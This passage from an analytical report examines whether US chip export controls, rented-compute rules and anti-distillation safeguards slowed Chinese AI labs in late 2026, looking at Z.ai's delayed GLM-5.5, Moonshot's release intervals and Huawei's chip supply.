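Each index score also has a margin of roughly plus or minus two to three points, which could hide modest Chinese progress between July and December. The American rise of seven points is too large to be noise, and most of it would probably have happened regardless of China's H20 supply. The episode suggests that Chinese frontier models did not rely heavily on new H20s, at least while smuggled and rented chips were available. It is weak evidence of what would happen if China lost access to new H20s, smuggled chips and rented chips all at once.

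### The autumn 2026 delays

Two sources came under pressure at almost the same time in autumn 2026. American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and Anthropic described new ones in October. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November.

A week later Reuters reported the first signs of trouble in an article carried by The Business Times. Z.ai had reportedly missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new compute rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

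Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner than limiting rented compute. Blocking distillation affects post-training and so delays updates to existing models, while compute limits affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. This distinction is useful but probably too sharp. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that by late 2026 post-training will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, and pretraining only 7 per cent. If Chinese laboratories are moving the same way, a compute shortage will slow their post-training too, at the same time as they have fewer American model outputs to use as a shortcut.

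Z.ai's own releases don't fit the distinction well. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its larger model was delayed. Chan's account implies that such updates should suffer first when distillation gets harder. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, so the update may have needed fewer distilled examples. The larger model may also have finished pretraining and been held up in post-training.

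The timing is evidence against the rule being the original cause of the delay. GLM-5.5 was due in November, the rule took effect on the 19th, and operators that already served Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get permission. A rule that may cut off a training run's chips in three months would not put the run behind schedule in a week, although a worried operator could have cut off a customer early. The rental market shows some sign of that. The same Business Times page reports that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19, but either lower Chinese demand or more supply could explain the fall.

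All the sources for the delays are anonymous, and their interests differ. Z.ai has shares listed in Hong Kong and plans a second listing in Shanghai, and investors would more easily forgive a delay imposed by Washington than an engineering failure. The claim that safeguards caused delays is more believable because it is less convenient for Z.ai. It implies that the company was using the outputs of American models when American officials were considering penalties for that. Moonshot's prediction might help it get Huawei chips or Beijing's permission to import H200s, but it would also encourage the officials in Washington who wrote the rule.

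Moonshot's figure also applies only if it loses all its overseas compute, which has not happened. If its development time is inversely proportional to compute, a doubling of that time would mean that about half of the compute behind its releases is overseas. ChinaTalk's November estimate puts the national average at about a fifth, though Paul Triolo thinks Moonshot relies on overseas chips more than most. By the formula given earlier, longer intervals between releases would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The national gap would grow by less if other laboratories released strong models in between.

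No measurement yet shows an effect. The 29-day increase on Raschka's scale between early November and early December reflects only the passage of time. New American models and the rebuilt index account for the gap of 47 to 65 points, which Tom's Hardware links to restrictions on Chinese laboratories. If Chinese laboratories take 64 to 95 days to catch up, as Moonshot did with its last two flagships, one of them should match Fable 5.2 by about the end of February 2027. Missing that date would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because gaps of that size have opened and closed before.

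Outsiders could separate the two causes by comparing delays across laboratories. If the loss of rented compute is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should be delayed most. If the loss of distillation is the main problem, the laboratories that collected the most text from American models should be delayed most, and by Anthropic's count those are also Alibaba and Moonshot. DeepSeek would be a more useful case, because Anthropic accuses it of heavy distillation but it has moved further towards Huawei's chips.

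### Do the controls work?

The case that American controls work has four premises:

1. Building and running the best models takes more advanced chips than China can make.
2. The controls keep many of the missing chips out of Chinese laboratories' hands.
3. The laboratories cannot make up the difference with better methods, distillation or electricity.
4. The gap is therefore wider than it would be without the controls.

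Huawei's output, under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, strongly supports the first premise, even though Chinese chips could handle a single pretraining run the size of Kimi K3's. The second premise was weak until November 2026. By the estimates in earlier sections, Chinese companies had smuggled or rented far more computing power than they had bought lawfully, so the controls mostly made it more expensive and harder to get. The new rule strengthens the premise if BIS can enforce it. The third premise is partly true. Electricity does not replace chips, and American laboratories can also use published methods, but distillation gave Chinese laboratories a shortcut, though how much it helped is unknown.

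Nobody can test the conclusion directly. Critics point out that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed further without them. For the same reason, supporters can't treat any particular gap as proof that the controls work. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a target, officials can read a narrow gap as a reason for more controls and a wide one as evidence that they work.

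The opposite argument is that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Its premise that Chinese companies would otherwise have chosen Nvidia is well supported, since they have largely preferred Nvidia's chips for training, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The claim that restrictions send customers to Chinese designers is also well supported. Executives of Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect laboratories to depend more on domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, calls the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term but also a "huge boost" to domestic replacement.

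American policy is only one cause of that shift. Beijing's rules on data centres and chip imports also contribute to it, and Beijing would probably have favoured Huawei even if American rules had been looser, though Chinese companies would have resisted more.

The weakest step is the claim that more orders lead to more chips. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, and more orders do not get it more high-bandwidth memory. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while separate controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit the supply. Software does improve as more people use it and report faults. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicts that the move to domestic chips will become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well together, which is more plausible for people's software habits than for the number of chips produced.

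Chan combines the two positions, forecasting that the gap will widen at first and that Chinese industry will later become less vulnerable. The positions are compatible because one is about how good Chinese models are now and the other is about where their chips will come from. They conflict only over when the gain in domestic supply will outweigh the loss of foreign chips.

Earlier estimates suggest that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its annual output would first reach about 1 million H100e around 2028, matching what Chinese companies were renting abroad in late 2026. That would replace what the companies lost but not the growth they had expected, since the Institute for Progress had forecast 2.8 million rented H100e by the end of 2027. Smuggled memory or faster progress at CXMT would bring the date forward.

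Which period matters more depends on the purpose of the controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in an essay quoted by Qian that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. If the controls are meant to allow such a slowdown, a few extra months of lead in 2027 are worth having even if Huawei is stronger in 2032. A government that mainly wanted to keep China dependent on American technology would conclude that the extra months are not worth a stronger Huawei.

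Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year", because observers will learn then whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs close to the standard of Western developers. Chan's preferred measure is the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the closest example so far, and it is well short of the frontier. Chinese models released in early 2027 will be weak evidence of the new rule's effect, since laboratories will have trained most of them before the February deadline. Models that start training after the deadline will probably not appear until the second half of the year.
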